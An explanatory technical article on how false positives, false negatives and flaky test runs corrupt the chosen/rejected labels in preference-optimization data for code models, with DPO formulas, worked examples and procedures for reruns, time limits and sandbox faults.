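# Label errors from weak tests and unstable execution in preference data for code models

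## How test results become preference labels and how their errors carry over

Code models are large language models that write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers train them first on a large body of existing code, then on instructions paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often, finally, on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimization). Each comparison uses a preference pair, which consists of two programs for the same problem, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

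People usually compare essays and chat replies themselves, but a computer can compare programs by running tests. Each problem comes with a test suite, a set of inputs and the outputs a correct program should give, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test. This takes little effort and looks objective, but the labels can be no better than the tests. A suite may miss a bug or reject a correct program, and some tests give different results on different runs. These faults put wrong labels into the training data. The number and type of wrong labels depend on the quality of the suite and on how often the model solves the problem.

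### Making the pairs

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a recent, fairly simple example in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. They took problems from the training portions of two public collections, TACO and APPS, and had the model they meant to train write eight candidate programs for each, using a sampling temperature (which controls how much the candidates vary) of 0.4. They ran every candidate on the test suite supplied with its problem and kept at most one program that passed and one that failed per problem. In pairwise preference training, the passing program is labeled chosen and the failing one rejected. A problem yields no pair if all eight candidates pass or all eight fail.

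Other pipelines follow the same steps with different quantities. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a ByteDance report on a model with about 8 billion parameters, describes running hundreds of candidates per prompt on generated unit tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. This produced about 20,000 pairs drawn from challenging examples. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 15 programs per problem at a temperature of 1.5, scored them with generated tests, and dropped pairs whose scores were identical or too close. The pipeline in *SkelDPO* (2026) targets speed as well as correctness, and runs each candidate 50 times to get stable timings.

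Preference training keeps the failing program as the rejected example so that the model learns to favor correct code over incorrect code. Supervised fine-tuning on passing programs alone can make both more likely. Zhang and colleagues found this with Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. As fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave to correct code, the probability of incorrect code rose as well.

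Nechnech and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail verdict marks an entire program as bad even if it fails only on one narrow edge case.

### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for preferences that people had expressed. It needs no separate model to score answers and no fresh sampling during training, only a fixed set of pairs. Training adjusts the model so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

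loss = −E [ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here x is the problem, y⁺ the chosen program and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes program y given x. The reference model π₀ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

The fraction π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen program. It equals 1 at the start and 2 once the program has become twice as likely. The other fraction does the same for the rejected program. The loss takes the logarithm of each fraction, multiplies it by β and subtracts the rejected program's result from the chosen program's. The difference, called the margin, is positive if training has made the chosen program more likely relative to the rejected one. β controls how far the model may drift from the reference; when β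 is large, a small drift produces a large margin. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the margin to a value between 0 and 1, and the outer negative logarithm turns this value into a penalty, which is high when the margin is strongly negative and near zero when it is strongly positive. E is the average over all the pairs.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen program and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). The margin starts at 0, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rises to about 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the two programs in the opposite order from the label.

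The formula uses only which program has which label, not whether either program is correct, so a mislabeled pair affects training just as a correctly labeled one does.

The loss also assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which every item has a hidden score and the chance of preferring one item to another is σ of the difference between their scores. If two items have equal scores, such a judge prefers each of them half the time, and over many comparisons the effects on training cancel out. But if two programs are both wrong and only one fails a test, a repeatable test suite favours the other every time. The standard loss also has no way to represent a verdict of "equal", a gap that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses.

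### False positives and false negatives

To call a label wrong, one needs a notion of correctness that does not depend on the suite. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, get one by assuming that each problem has an ideal test, which judges every possible program rightly. A real suite is a stand-in for that ideal. (The assumption is a little generous. Some problem statements leave open what a program should do with, say, an empty list, and there the ideal test would have to settle a question that the author of the problem never did.)

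Suppose a function should return the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting if the list has odd length, and the average of the two middle values if it has even length. The test suite has three tests, which use a list of one number and unsorted lists of three and five numbers, so no test covers a list of even length. Each test compares the printed output with the expected text.

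In this example, a model writes ten programs to compute the median of a list, and six are wrong. Three of the wrong programs never sort the list. The other three sort it but return the element at the middle position regardless of the list's length, so for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 they return 3 instead of 2.5. The remaining four programs are correct, but one always computes an average and therefore prints 2.0 when the test suite's expected output is 2.

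The suite catches the three programs that do not sort. It passes the three that mishandle even lists, and each of these is a false positive, a wrong program that passes. It also fails the program that prints 2.0, which makes that one a false negative, a correct program that fails. Two rates describe the suite:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the suite passes, here 3 out of 4, or 75%.
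- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. The false positive rate is one minus this, also 50%.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates to diagnose problems with tests. A low TNR suggests that the tests cover too few cases, as with the missing even lists. A low TPR suggests that some tests are wrong, since a correct program should never fail a valid test. Other authors call the TPR "recall" or "completeness" and the TNR "soundness".

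A program can fail a test because the program is wrong or because the test run broke down. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong program as rejected only if the test ran properly, and it leaves results from broken runs out of training. Without such a rule, a test suite that crashes on every program would have a perfect true negative rate (TNR).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that unit tests tend towards false positives. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key tend towards false negatives, mostly rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. The survey also separates random errors, which are equally likely for any program, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the program. The test suite for the median function errs systematically because it passes the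 even-length bug every time the model produces it.

Systematic errors are a particular risk when a model writes both the program and the tests. Tao and colleagues describe a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. A model that doesn't account for this case may repair the function for non-empty lists and test it only on non-empty lists, so the test passes despite the bug. More tests from the same model may not help, because they can omit the same case.

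### What the pairs contain

From the ten median programs one can count the pairs directly. Six programs pass, three correct and three wrong. Four fail, three wrong and one correct. Taking one from each group gives 24 possible pairs:

- In 9 the chosen program is correct and the rejected one wrong, as the label claims.
- In 9 both programs are wrong.
- In 3 both are correct.
- In 3 the chosen program is wrong and the rejected one correct.

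The last group contains reversed pairs, such as the one that ranks the program that mishandles even lists above the program that prints 2.0. The 12 pairs in which both programs are wrong or both are correct are tied pairs. The label is meant to mark a difference between correct and incorrect, which tied pairs lack. The preference may still be meaningful, since a median function that works on odd lists is arguably better than one that never sorts. Reversed and tied pairs affect training differently, so it is useful to count them separately.

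The general case needs three numbers. Let p be the solve rate, the share of the model's programs for the problem that are really correct, let a be the suite's TPR, and let b be its false positive rate. Of all the programs sampled, a share pa is correct and passes, and a share (1−p)b is wrong and passes. The share of passing programs that are correct, often called the precision, is therefore

c = pa / (pa + (1−p)b)

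By the same reasoning, the share of failing programs that are wrong is

w = (1−p)(1−b) / ((1−p)(1−b) + p(1−a))

If the chosen program is drawn at random from those that pass and the rejected one is drawn independently at random from those that fail, the probability of each combination of correct and wrong programs is the product of the probabilities for the two draws. The table gives the results for a suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, on one problem that the model solves 20% of the time and another that it solves 2% of the time.

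| | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing programs that are correct | c | 70.4% | 16.2% |
| Failing programs that are wrong | w | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Pairs in the right order | cw | 69.4% | 16.2% |
| Tied pairs, both wrong | (1−c)w | 29.2% | 83.7% |
| Tied pairs, both correct | c(1−w) | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Reversed pairs | (1−c)(1−w) | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These percentages are illustrative, not published measurements. The example's test suite would meet the standard Wang and colleagues used for the high-quality part of their dataset, where they kept problems if both TPR and TNR were at least 0.9.

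In the column for p = 0.2, nearly a third of the labels record a difference that does not exist, but only one pair in 250 is reversed. A reversed pair requires two errors, a false positive for the chosen program and a false negative for the rejected one, whereas a single error is enough to turn a tie into a preference. The ratio of reversed to correctly ordered pairs is b(1−a) / (a(1−b)), which does not depend on p. For this suite, the ratio is about 0.6% on every problem, easy or hard. It was one third in the median example, where both errors were common.

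Reversed pairs outnumber correctly ordered ones only when b exceeds a, that is, when the suite is more likely to pass a wrong program than a correct one. A suite with faulty tests that fail almost every correct program can come close to this. Gupta and Joshi use the difference a − b, called Youden's index, to measure how much signal remains in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on the verdict for each individual program. Learning goes in the right direction, if slowly, when the index is positive, and in the wrong direction when it is negative.

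The index is an incomplete measure of label quality for pairs because it does not account for ties. For example, two suites can have the same index of 0.85 on the problem with p = 0.2 but differ widely in how many pairs they order correctly. If a suite never passes a wrong program but fails 15% of correct ones, 96% of its pairs are in the right order. If it passes every correct program and 15% of wrong ones, only 62.5% are. On a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, the two figures are reversed. Which error does more harm therefore depends on whether correct or wrong programs are more common. Where the model mostly fails, wrong programs are more common, so passing wrong programs does more harm than failing correct ones. A similar asymmetry appears in one of the reinforcement learning studies that Gupta and Joshi review, where false positives did more harm than false negatives at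 an equal index on code generation.

Someone with limited time to improve a test suite would gain more by reducing false positives first. In the case with p = 0.2, removing every false negative would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs from 69% to 71%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 82%.

### Why hard problems suffer most

Nothing about the suite changed between the two columns of the table. What changed is the supply of correct programs. Written as odds, the precision is

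c / (1−c) = p / (1−p) × a / b

so the odds that a passing program is correct are the odds that any program is correct, multiplied by a fixed factor for the suite, here 9.5. At p = 0.02 there are 49 wrong programs for every correct one, and a factor of 9.5 cannot make up for that. To bring the hard problem back to the 70% precision of the easier one, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

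Measurements show the same decline with difficulty. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten programs per problem from several models on 1,253 competition problems. It compared the verdicts of existing test suites with true verdicts from official tests or the competition site's own judge. Among the programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model, that passed the TACO suites, 96% were correct on the easiest problems, 76% and 54% on the next two levels, and 18% on the hardest. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the share fell from nearly 100% on the easiest problems to 63% on the hardest. The match between this 18% and the illustration's 16% is a coincidence, but the formula predicts both the fall with difficulty and the gentler fall for the stronger model.

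TACO is also one of the two collections Nechnech and colleagues used. The figures do not carry over directly, because their models filled in the functions of a ready-made outline, which presumably made the problems easier.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the same algebra to study a different question: whether a weak model can match a strong one by writing programs until one passes the tests. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, they estimated a solve rate of 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones, with a suite that rejects 75% of wrong programs and no correct ones. With these values, the formulas above imply that 96% of passing programs are correct on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. Because the suite rejects no correct programs, no pairs can be reversed, and the other 63% of pairs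 from hard tasks would be ties between two wrong programs.

Across many models, Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the ordinary tests are more likely to fail a more thorough set if they come from a weaker model. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but part of the pattern would be expected anyway, because a lower solve rate lowers the precision (the share of passing programs that are correct) even if each wrong program is no more likely to pass.

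StarCoder2's developers built a dataset from the model's own programs and tests, keeping what ran successfully. Liu and colleagues had a much larger model judge the programs, and it rated only 48% of them correct. The judge makes mistakes too, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that precision can be about one half in data that people train models on.

Weak tests also change which problems enter the dataset. With eight samples and a perfect suite, a problem with p = 0.02 would produce a passing program about 15% of the time and would otherwise drop out. With the suite in the illustration, it produces one about 63% of the time, and most of the additional pairs are ties. Drawing more samples does not fix this. If a model cannot solve a problem and the suite passes 1% of its wrong programs, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 candidates passes, and every pair from that problem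 then consists of two wrong programs. A small false positive rate therefore does the most damage in pipelines that draw hundreds of candidates and favour challenging problems, such as the one in *Seed-Coder*.

The formulas hold for one problem at a time, and they need the values of a and b for the programs that the model in question writes, which can differ from the suite's values on other people's code. He et al. report that 30% of the wrong programs from their three models failed for being too slow, compared with 15% of the wrong programs by human contestants. A suite with only small inputs will miss most slow programs, so a TNR measured on human submissions may be too high for programs written by models. The draws may also not be independent. Many pipelines select the chosen program by a score rather than at random, and if that score favors the same wrong programs that the tests miss,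 the share of wrong programs among the chosen can exceed what the formula gives.

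## Getting a repeatable result from each test run

Running the same tests on the same program often gives the same verdict, but some tests, called flaky tests, can both pass and fail on an unchanged program. The formulas so far treat the verdict as fixed. A single run of a flaky test can make a correct program the rejected example or a wrong program the chosen one. If the pipeline stores only the label, nobody can find either error afterwards.

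### Why the same program passes and fails

For example, a model might be asked to write a function that removes repeated words from a list and keeps the remaining words in their original order. It writes a program that converts the list to a Python set and back, which is wrong because a set has no defined order. Python arranges a set's elements by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the elements, and since version 3.3 it has by default mixed a new random value into the hashes of strings each time it starts. The program therefore passes a test with two distinct words in roughly half of all runs.

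Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, collected cases with other causes from published Python packages. One test shuffles a deck of cards and checks that the top card has changed, so it fails whenever the same card lands on top again. Another schedules a job for every five minutes and checks that the next run is at least a second away, so it fails if it starts just before the job is due. A third requests coordinates from an online map service and fails when the reply takes longer than ten seconds. A program that converts timestamps to dates using the machine's local time zone can also pass on one server and fail on another.

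The order of the tests matters if they share something, such as a file or a global variable. Some tests fail because an earlier test has changed the shared item. Others fail because the test that sets it up has not run yet. Shuffling the tests or running them in parallel can therefore change the verdict even when the program is the same.

When a program does several things at once, a test's result can also depend on timing. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test that sends two web requests through a recording proxy and then checks that the proxy has recorded both. The proxy runs at the same time as the test, and on a busy machine the test often makes its check before the proxy has finished recording. The test failed in 51 of 100 runs on a deliberately overloaded machine and in none of 100 ordinary runs.

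The expected answers can be unstable in the same way. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a model write tests. They run each test's function call on a reference solution and replace a wrong predicted answer with the value the solution returned. This saves many tests that would otherwise be useless. But if a reference solution's output depends on hash order or today's date, the method stores one of several possible answers, and equally good programs will sometimes fail. Running the reference solution a few times under different seeds before storing its answer would catch most of these cases.

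How much instability a pipeline faces depends on the kind of programming problems it uses. Competition problems, where a program reads text and prints text, seldom involve a network or shared files, so most of the instability comes from the program itself and the load on the machine. In repository tasks, where a model repairs an existing project and must pass the project's own tests, every cause above can occur.

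### How common flaky results are

Gruber and colleagues report the largest count of flaky tests in Python. They ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 packages 400 times each, 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in shuffled order. Of these tests, 7,571 (0.86%) were flaky, meaning they both passed and failed. The flaky tests came from only 1,006 packages (4.5%), an average of about 7.5 per affected package. This clustering helps anyone building preference pairs, since dropping a small share of the problems removes much of the instability.

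Test order accounted for 59% of the flaky tests. Another 28% failed because of infrastructure problems, such as a full disk or a dependency that the package installer had not fetched. In these cases, every run on one machine failed for a while, and then every run passed again. The project's own code or tests caused the remaining 13%. The researchers classified 100 of these by hand and attributed 42 to network access and 37 to random numbers.

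Such counts do not carry over well from one machine to another. Leal and colleagues were able to run 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had found flaky for reasons other than test order or infrastructure. They ran each test on their own hardware, 100 times normally and 100 times under heavy load. Only 62 (45%) both passed and failed, and 61 of the others passed every time. Part of the gap may arise because the original study ran whole suites, while this one ran each test alone. Still, a published list of flaky tests is a poor substitute for checking them on the machines that will produce the labels.

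In the same experiment, the researchers caught 51 flaky tests under load and 49 without it. Load made little difference to most flaky tests, but a few, such as the proxy test, depended on it almost entirely.

For training on repository tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used three reruns to filter out tasks with inconsistent results. This left 2,272 tasks from SWE-Gym and 1,200 from SWE-rebench, two collections of executable software repair tasks. They acknowledge that some inconsistency remains, and three runs probably miss most tests that fail only rarely, based on the rerun calculation below.

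A sandbox can also be wrong in the same way every time. gVisor is a sandbox runtime that sits between a program and the Linux kernel and handles the program's system calls. Where gVisor behaves differently from Linux, a correct program may fail on every run, and rerunning it in the same sandbox won't expose the error. According to gVisor (2026), engineers at Tencent look for these differences by running the same test cases against a baseline. They have hundreds of thousands of projects in more than a dozen languages, too many to examine by hand, so they use AI coding agents to analyze the differences.

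### Time limits, memory limits and crashed sandboxes

Every sandbox needs a time limit, because some generated programs never stop. Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and a correct program needs 1.5 seconds on an idle machine. If the pipeline starts twice as many programs as the machine has processor cores, each program gets about half a core, so the correct program takes about 3 seconds and fails.

The usual remedy is to limit processor time, which counts only the time a core spends on the program, instead of clock time. This helps a lot but does not remove the problem, because programs on the same machine also slow each other down by competing for memory and cache. A limit on clock time is still necessary because a program that merely waits uses almost no processor time.

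A test that checks timing can fail by running slightly over its limit. Gruber and colleagues show a test with a 200-millisecond deadline that failed because it took 201.15 milliseconds. Leal and colleagues ran a test that sleeps for one second and allows an error of 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 ordinary runs but failed 6 of 100 under load. The load also prevented more tests from completing their 100 runs: 18 of the 137 did not finish, compared with 3 under normal conditions.

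When part of the sandbox breaks, the simplest programs for running tests return "false", the same value they return for a wrong answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in a reinforcement learning project in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. Their first sandbox ran tests asynchronously through pools of worker processes. They later found that it could crash and produce incorrect test results, so they rebuilt it on plain multiprocessing. The sandbox also stops any process that uses more than 50 gigabytes of memory and returns false. Another sandbox they tried, from the PRIME project, occasionally marked correct programs as wrong. They give no rates for these faults.

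Developers accept some of this risk for speed. *Code-R1* (ganler, 2025), an open reinforcement learning project, reports that running Python in Docker containers was generally reliable but handled only about 20 programs per second on 192 cores. Some alternatives produced timeouts from running too many programs at once and errors from exceeding operating system limits. The project settled on firejail, a lighter sandbox.

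*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports much higher speeds. On 8,192 Python problems, the system handled 39 problems per second on one 64-core machine, against 25 and 15 for two widely used alternatives, partly by running each problem's tests in parallel. It also has separate time limits for compilation, each test and the whole session, which helps with diagnosis. If a session runs out of time although no single test was slow, the likely cause is a queue. The paper measures speed but not how many verdicts change when the machine is fully loaded, so anyone who adopts a fast sandbox has to measure that on their own setup.

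A timeout can also hide what would have happened next. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, examined this on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. They took programs by models with 32 billion parameters that had exceeded a resource limit and ran them again with 100 times the original time. They did this in 18 conditions, which differed in how strict the training tests had been and in which tools the model could use. Each condition had between 69 and 167 such programs. The ranges across conditions were wide:

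| Outcome with 100 times the time | Share of the programs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 16–40% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 1–11% |
| Ran out of memory | 5–14% |
| Still ran out of time | 42–68% |

The programs that ran out of memory typically built large tables or kept a whole search in memory. In the first run, they hit the time limit before the memory limit, so they were recorded as timeouts. For the programs still undecided, the researchers asked another language model several times whether the logic was correct and took the majority answer. After both steps, they counted 5–32% of the original programs as wrong rather than slow. The upper end of that range depends heavily on the judging model's answers.

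A program that times out but passes when given 100 times as long failed because it is slow, not because the machine was busy. Competition problems normally require a fast algorithm, and the study still counts these programs as failures. In preference pairs, the correct label depends on what "chosen" means. If it means correct and fast, slow programs belong among the rejected. If it means only correct, up to two in five of the programs rejected for time are mislabeled. Recording timeouts separately from other failures allows either definition to be applied later.

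### What another run can show

Gruber and colleagues estimated how many runs it takes to recognize a flaky test. After a failure, one rerun is usually enough, because most flaky tests whose cause is not test order have at least a 95% chance of passing on the next run. After a pass, it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that the test is not flaky.

Both figures follow from the fact that most flaky tests fail rarely. If a test fails in a share f of runs on a correct program, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

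1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% at n = 170 gives f ≈ 1.75%. After such a test fails, it has a 98% chance of passing the next run, so one rerun will almost always expose it. But if the test has only passed so far, it will usually take many more runs to see a failure. Three runs give mixed results only about 5% of the time, so a three-run filter catches mainly the flakiest tests.

The estimate for reruns after a failure leaves out infrastructure faults. When a disk is full, an immediate rerun on the same machine also fails, so the failure looks repeatable.

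Fortunately a pipeline need not certify every test, because the label depends on the whole suite. Suppose a suite has 20 tests, each of which fails a correct program in 0.5% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

so a single run rejects almost one correct program in ten, although each test looks excellent on its own. The accumulation also makes the fault easier to find. To see a given test fail once with 95% probability takes about 600 runs. To see the suite fail once takes 30. Running a known correct program 30 times through the whole suite is therefore a cheap first check.

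### Three rules for repeated runs

This suite can be used to compare the three common rules for labeling programs. The first is to run every program once. The second is to rerun only the failures and accept a program if the rerun passes, as many software teams do. The third is to run every program several times and label it only if all runs agree.

The table applies each rule to two programs. One is correct but spuriously fails 9.5% of its runs. The other is the program that loses word order, and it passes half of its runs.

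| Rule | Correct program: passes / fails / no label | Wrong program: passes / fails / no label |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90.5% / 9.5% / – | 50% / 50% / – |
| Rerun failures once | 99.1% / 0.9% / – | 75% / 25% / – |
| Two runs must agree | 81.8% / 0.9% / 17.3% | 25% / 25% / 50% |
| Three runs must agree | 74.0% / 0.1% / 25.9% | 12.5% / 12.5% / 75% |

Rerunning failures lets nearly all the correct programs pass, but it also gives the wrong program more chances to pass. With up to three reruns, the wrong program would pass 94% of the time. The rule makes sense for a team with a stable product that wants to know whether a test failure is real. Generated programs are different because many of them are wrong, and some of the wrong ones pass or fail by chance.

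The effect of reruns on the labels depends on how many wrong programs sometimes pass by chance. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time, correct programs pass 90% of their runs, a tenth of the wrong programs pass half of theirs, and the other wrong programs always fail. After one run, 82% of the passing programs are correct. Rerunning each failure once and accepting a pass lowers that share to 77%, and requiring a program to pass two runs raises it to 89%. On a problem that the model solves only 2% of the time, the three shares are 27%, 21% and 40%.

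Rerunning failures does reduce the number of correct programs in the failing half of the pair. On the easier problem, they make up 2.4% of failing programs after a single run and 0.2% after the rerun. Requiring two runs to agree gives the same result, because under both rules a program has to fail twice to count as failing. The rules differ only on programs that would pass one run and fail the other, which rerunning failures accepts and the agreement rule drops.

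Sampling many programs per problem also creates more chances for a wrong program to pass by luck, even if each program runs only once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counted a repository problem as solved if any of 250 attempts passed the project's tests, and the share of solved problems rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250. With that many attempts, a rare lucky pass on a flaky suite can make an unsolved problem look solved, just as a small false positive rate can.

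Requiring two runs to agree leaves 17% of correct programs without a label. This loss is harmful on hard problems, where correct programs are scarce. It is better to make the tests more stable before adding more runs. If each test failed spuriously in 0.05% of runs instead of 0.5%, the same requirement would drop only about 2% of correct programs.

All these figures assume that the second run is independent of the first. If half of the spurious failures came from faults that outlast the rerun, nearly 5% of correct programs would fail twice, instead of 0.9%. A rerun is more informative on a different machine and after a delay. Gruber and colleagues spread their runs over different machines and left several hours between batches. They could then distinguish infrastructure faults from flaky code by checking whether the results changed within a batch or only between batches.

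### A working procedure

The order of the steps matters, because rerunning programs in a faulty environment mostly wastes them.

**It is best to check the data and the sandbox together before sampling anything.** ganler also recommends this for every new dataset and environment. The project validated the TACO collection this way and kept about 10,000 of its 26,000 problems. Its model averaged 62.5 on three benchmarks, against 39.9 for a model trained on larger unfiltered collections. The developers think validated data and sandboxes are the likely reason, but the two models started from different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive. One way to check is to run each problem's reference solution 30 times with the machine as busy as it will be later. A solution that fails every time suggests a wrong test or a mismatched environment, while one that fails occasionally suggests a flaky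 test or an overloaded sandbox.

Every run should have the same package versions, date, time zone and test order, and no network access unless the problem needs it. With only one fixed hash seed, the program that loses the order of the words either passes every time or fails every time. Its result is then repeatable but no more informative, and a random error has become a systematic one. A short fixed list of seeds avoids this. The first run of every program uses the first seed and the second run uses the second, so anyone can repeat both.

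**Time limits should be based on measured running times.** A reasonable limit is perhaps two or three times the slowest run of the reference solutions under full load. A much larger margin would let many slow programs pass, and the HARDTESTGEN measurements showed that slowness is a common fault in the wrong programs that models write. If the reference solution is in C++ and the model writes Python, the limit should be based on the running time of a correct Python program.

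**Record the kind of failure.** A single true or false is not enough to decide what to do next:

| Outcome | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Bug in the program, or a wrong or flaky test | Run again with another seed |
| Error raised by the program | Bug, or a package missing from the sandbox | See whether a known correct program fails too |
| Over the time limit | Slow algorithm, busy machine, or heavy memory use | Run alone with more time |
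| Over the memory limit | Wasteful program, or a machine short of memory | Run alone with the same limit |
| Sandbox fault | Crashed worker, full disk, failed installation | Retry on another machine |

The pipeline should never record a sandbox fault as a label. If a few retries on different machines all end in a fault, it should discard the program. The number of faults is also worth tracking, and a simple way to do this is to include a known correct program in every batch, since any failure of that program must come from the tests or the sandbox. After 3,000 such runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for that program is below about 0.1%.

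If a program times out but passes within the normal limit when rerun alone, load probably caused the timeout. If it passes only with extra time, the program is slow, and its label depends on whether speed is part of the goal.

Many pipelines keep only one or two pairs per problem, so they can run every candidate once and repeat the runs only for the few programs they intend to use. The program that loses the order of the words has a 3% chance of passing all five of five runs, while a correct program on the improved suite, with a spurious failure rate of 0.05% per test, has a 95% chance. If a selected program gives mixed results, the pipeline replaces it with the next candidate. The unstable program should not become a rejected example, because a flaky test can give a correct program mixed results, and the model would learn to avoid code that may well be correct.

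## Measuring how many wrong programs pass

A test verdict can be wrong even if it is the same on every run. If no test exercises a program's bug, the program passes every time. Measuring how often this happens requires other evidence of which programs are correct.

### A wrong program that passes every test

One HumanEval task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT wrote a function that finds the common elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set, which discards the order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that the function still passes HumanEval's tests. In one test, the lists are 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, and the function correctly returns 2, 3. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

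The cause is how the standard version of Python stores sets. A small set has eight slots, and an integer goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2 and 3 therefore come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. The program that lost the order of words had a similar bug, but Python does not randomize the hashes of integers, so this function behaves the same way on every run and only a new input can expose the bug.

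### Why suites miss bugs

The simplest reason wrong programs pass is that there are too few tests. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per task, and only 7.3 excluding four tasks that have more than 100 each.

Adding tests helps only if they differ from the existing ones. Liu and colleagues used a framework called EvalPlus to extend the HumanEval suites to an average of 764.1 tests per task, which lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2%. A selection of about 16 tests per task lowered it almost as far, to 78.0%, so most of the others caught nothing new. The researchers also tried selecting tests only to run every branch of the reference solution, but a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so this selection caught only about a fifth of the wrong programs that the full set caught and the original tests missed.

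*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes this redundancy with a table of which tests each wrong program fails, with one row per program and one column per test. Two tests that fail the same programs have identical columns, so the second adds no information. The rank of the table (the largest number of linearly independent columns) is an upper limit on how many tests it takes to tell the failure patterns apart. This holds only for the programs in the table, and a test that is redundant for them may still catch a new bug in a later model's code.

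Many suites also lack edge cases. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen programs that passed the standard tests of HumanEval or MBPP (another collection of short Python problems) but failed extended tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to integers. It passed because the standard tests contained only integers. Another sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped repeated words.

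Finally, the inputs may be too small to expose a slow algorithm. The competition site Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters, so suites copied from it lack the largest inputs. A language model that writes test inputs directly also cannot produce very large ones, such as a graph with a million vertices.

Even a large input may not expose a slow program. He and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root by walking the whole path from each node separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short, and the program needs on the order of a million steps. If the tree is a single chain, the program needs about 5 billion. A suite with only random trees will pass the slow program however large the trees are.

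### Two rates with the same name

The false positive rate b in the earlier formulas is the share of wrong programs that pass. Many papers use the same name for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 − c in those formulas. Statisticians call this second quantity the false discovery rate. The suite in the first illustration had a false positive rate of 10%, but its false discovery rate was 30% on the problem the model solved 20% of the time and 84% on the one it solved 2% of the time.

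The false discovery rate directly measures errors among the chosen programs, while the false positive rate is needed to predict what will happen at another solve rate. One can convert between them if the share of samples that pass is known. Let q be that share and d the false discovery rate. If the suite rejects no correct programs, then

b = qd / (1 − q(1 − d))

For example, if 20% of a model's programs pass and 30% of those are wrong, the false positive rate is about 7%.

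### Reading passing programs by hand

The most direct check is to read some of the programs that passed. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, did this for three collections of problems. From each, they randomly selected 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem. They called the share of these programs that were wrong a false positive rate, but it is a false discovery rate.

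| Collection | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after changes | 204 | 4% | 46% |

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" made two changes to its own dataset, CodeContests. It added up to 200 tests per problem by altering existing inputs, for example by increasing a number or swapping characters, and kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. For problems reserved for evaluation, it also required at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different expected outputs, which removed problems that a program could solve by always printing "YES".

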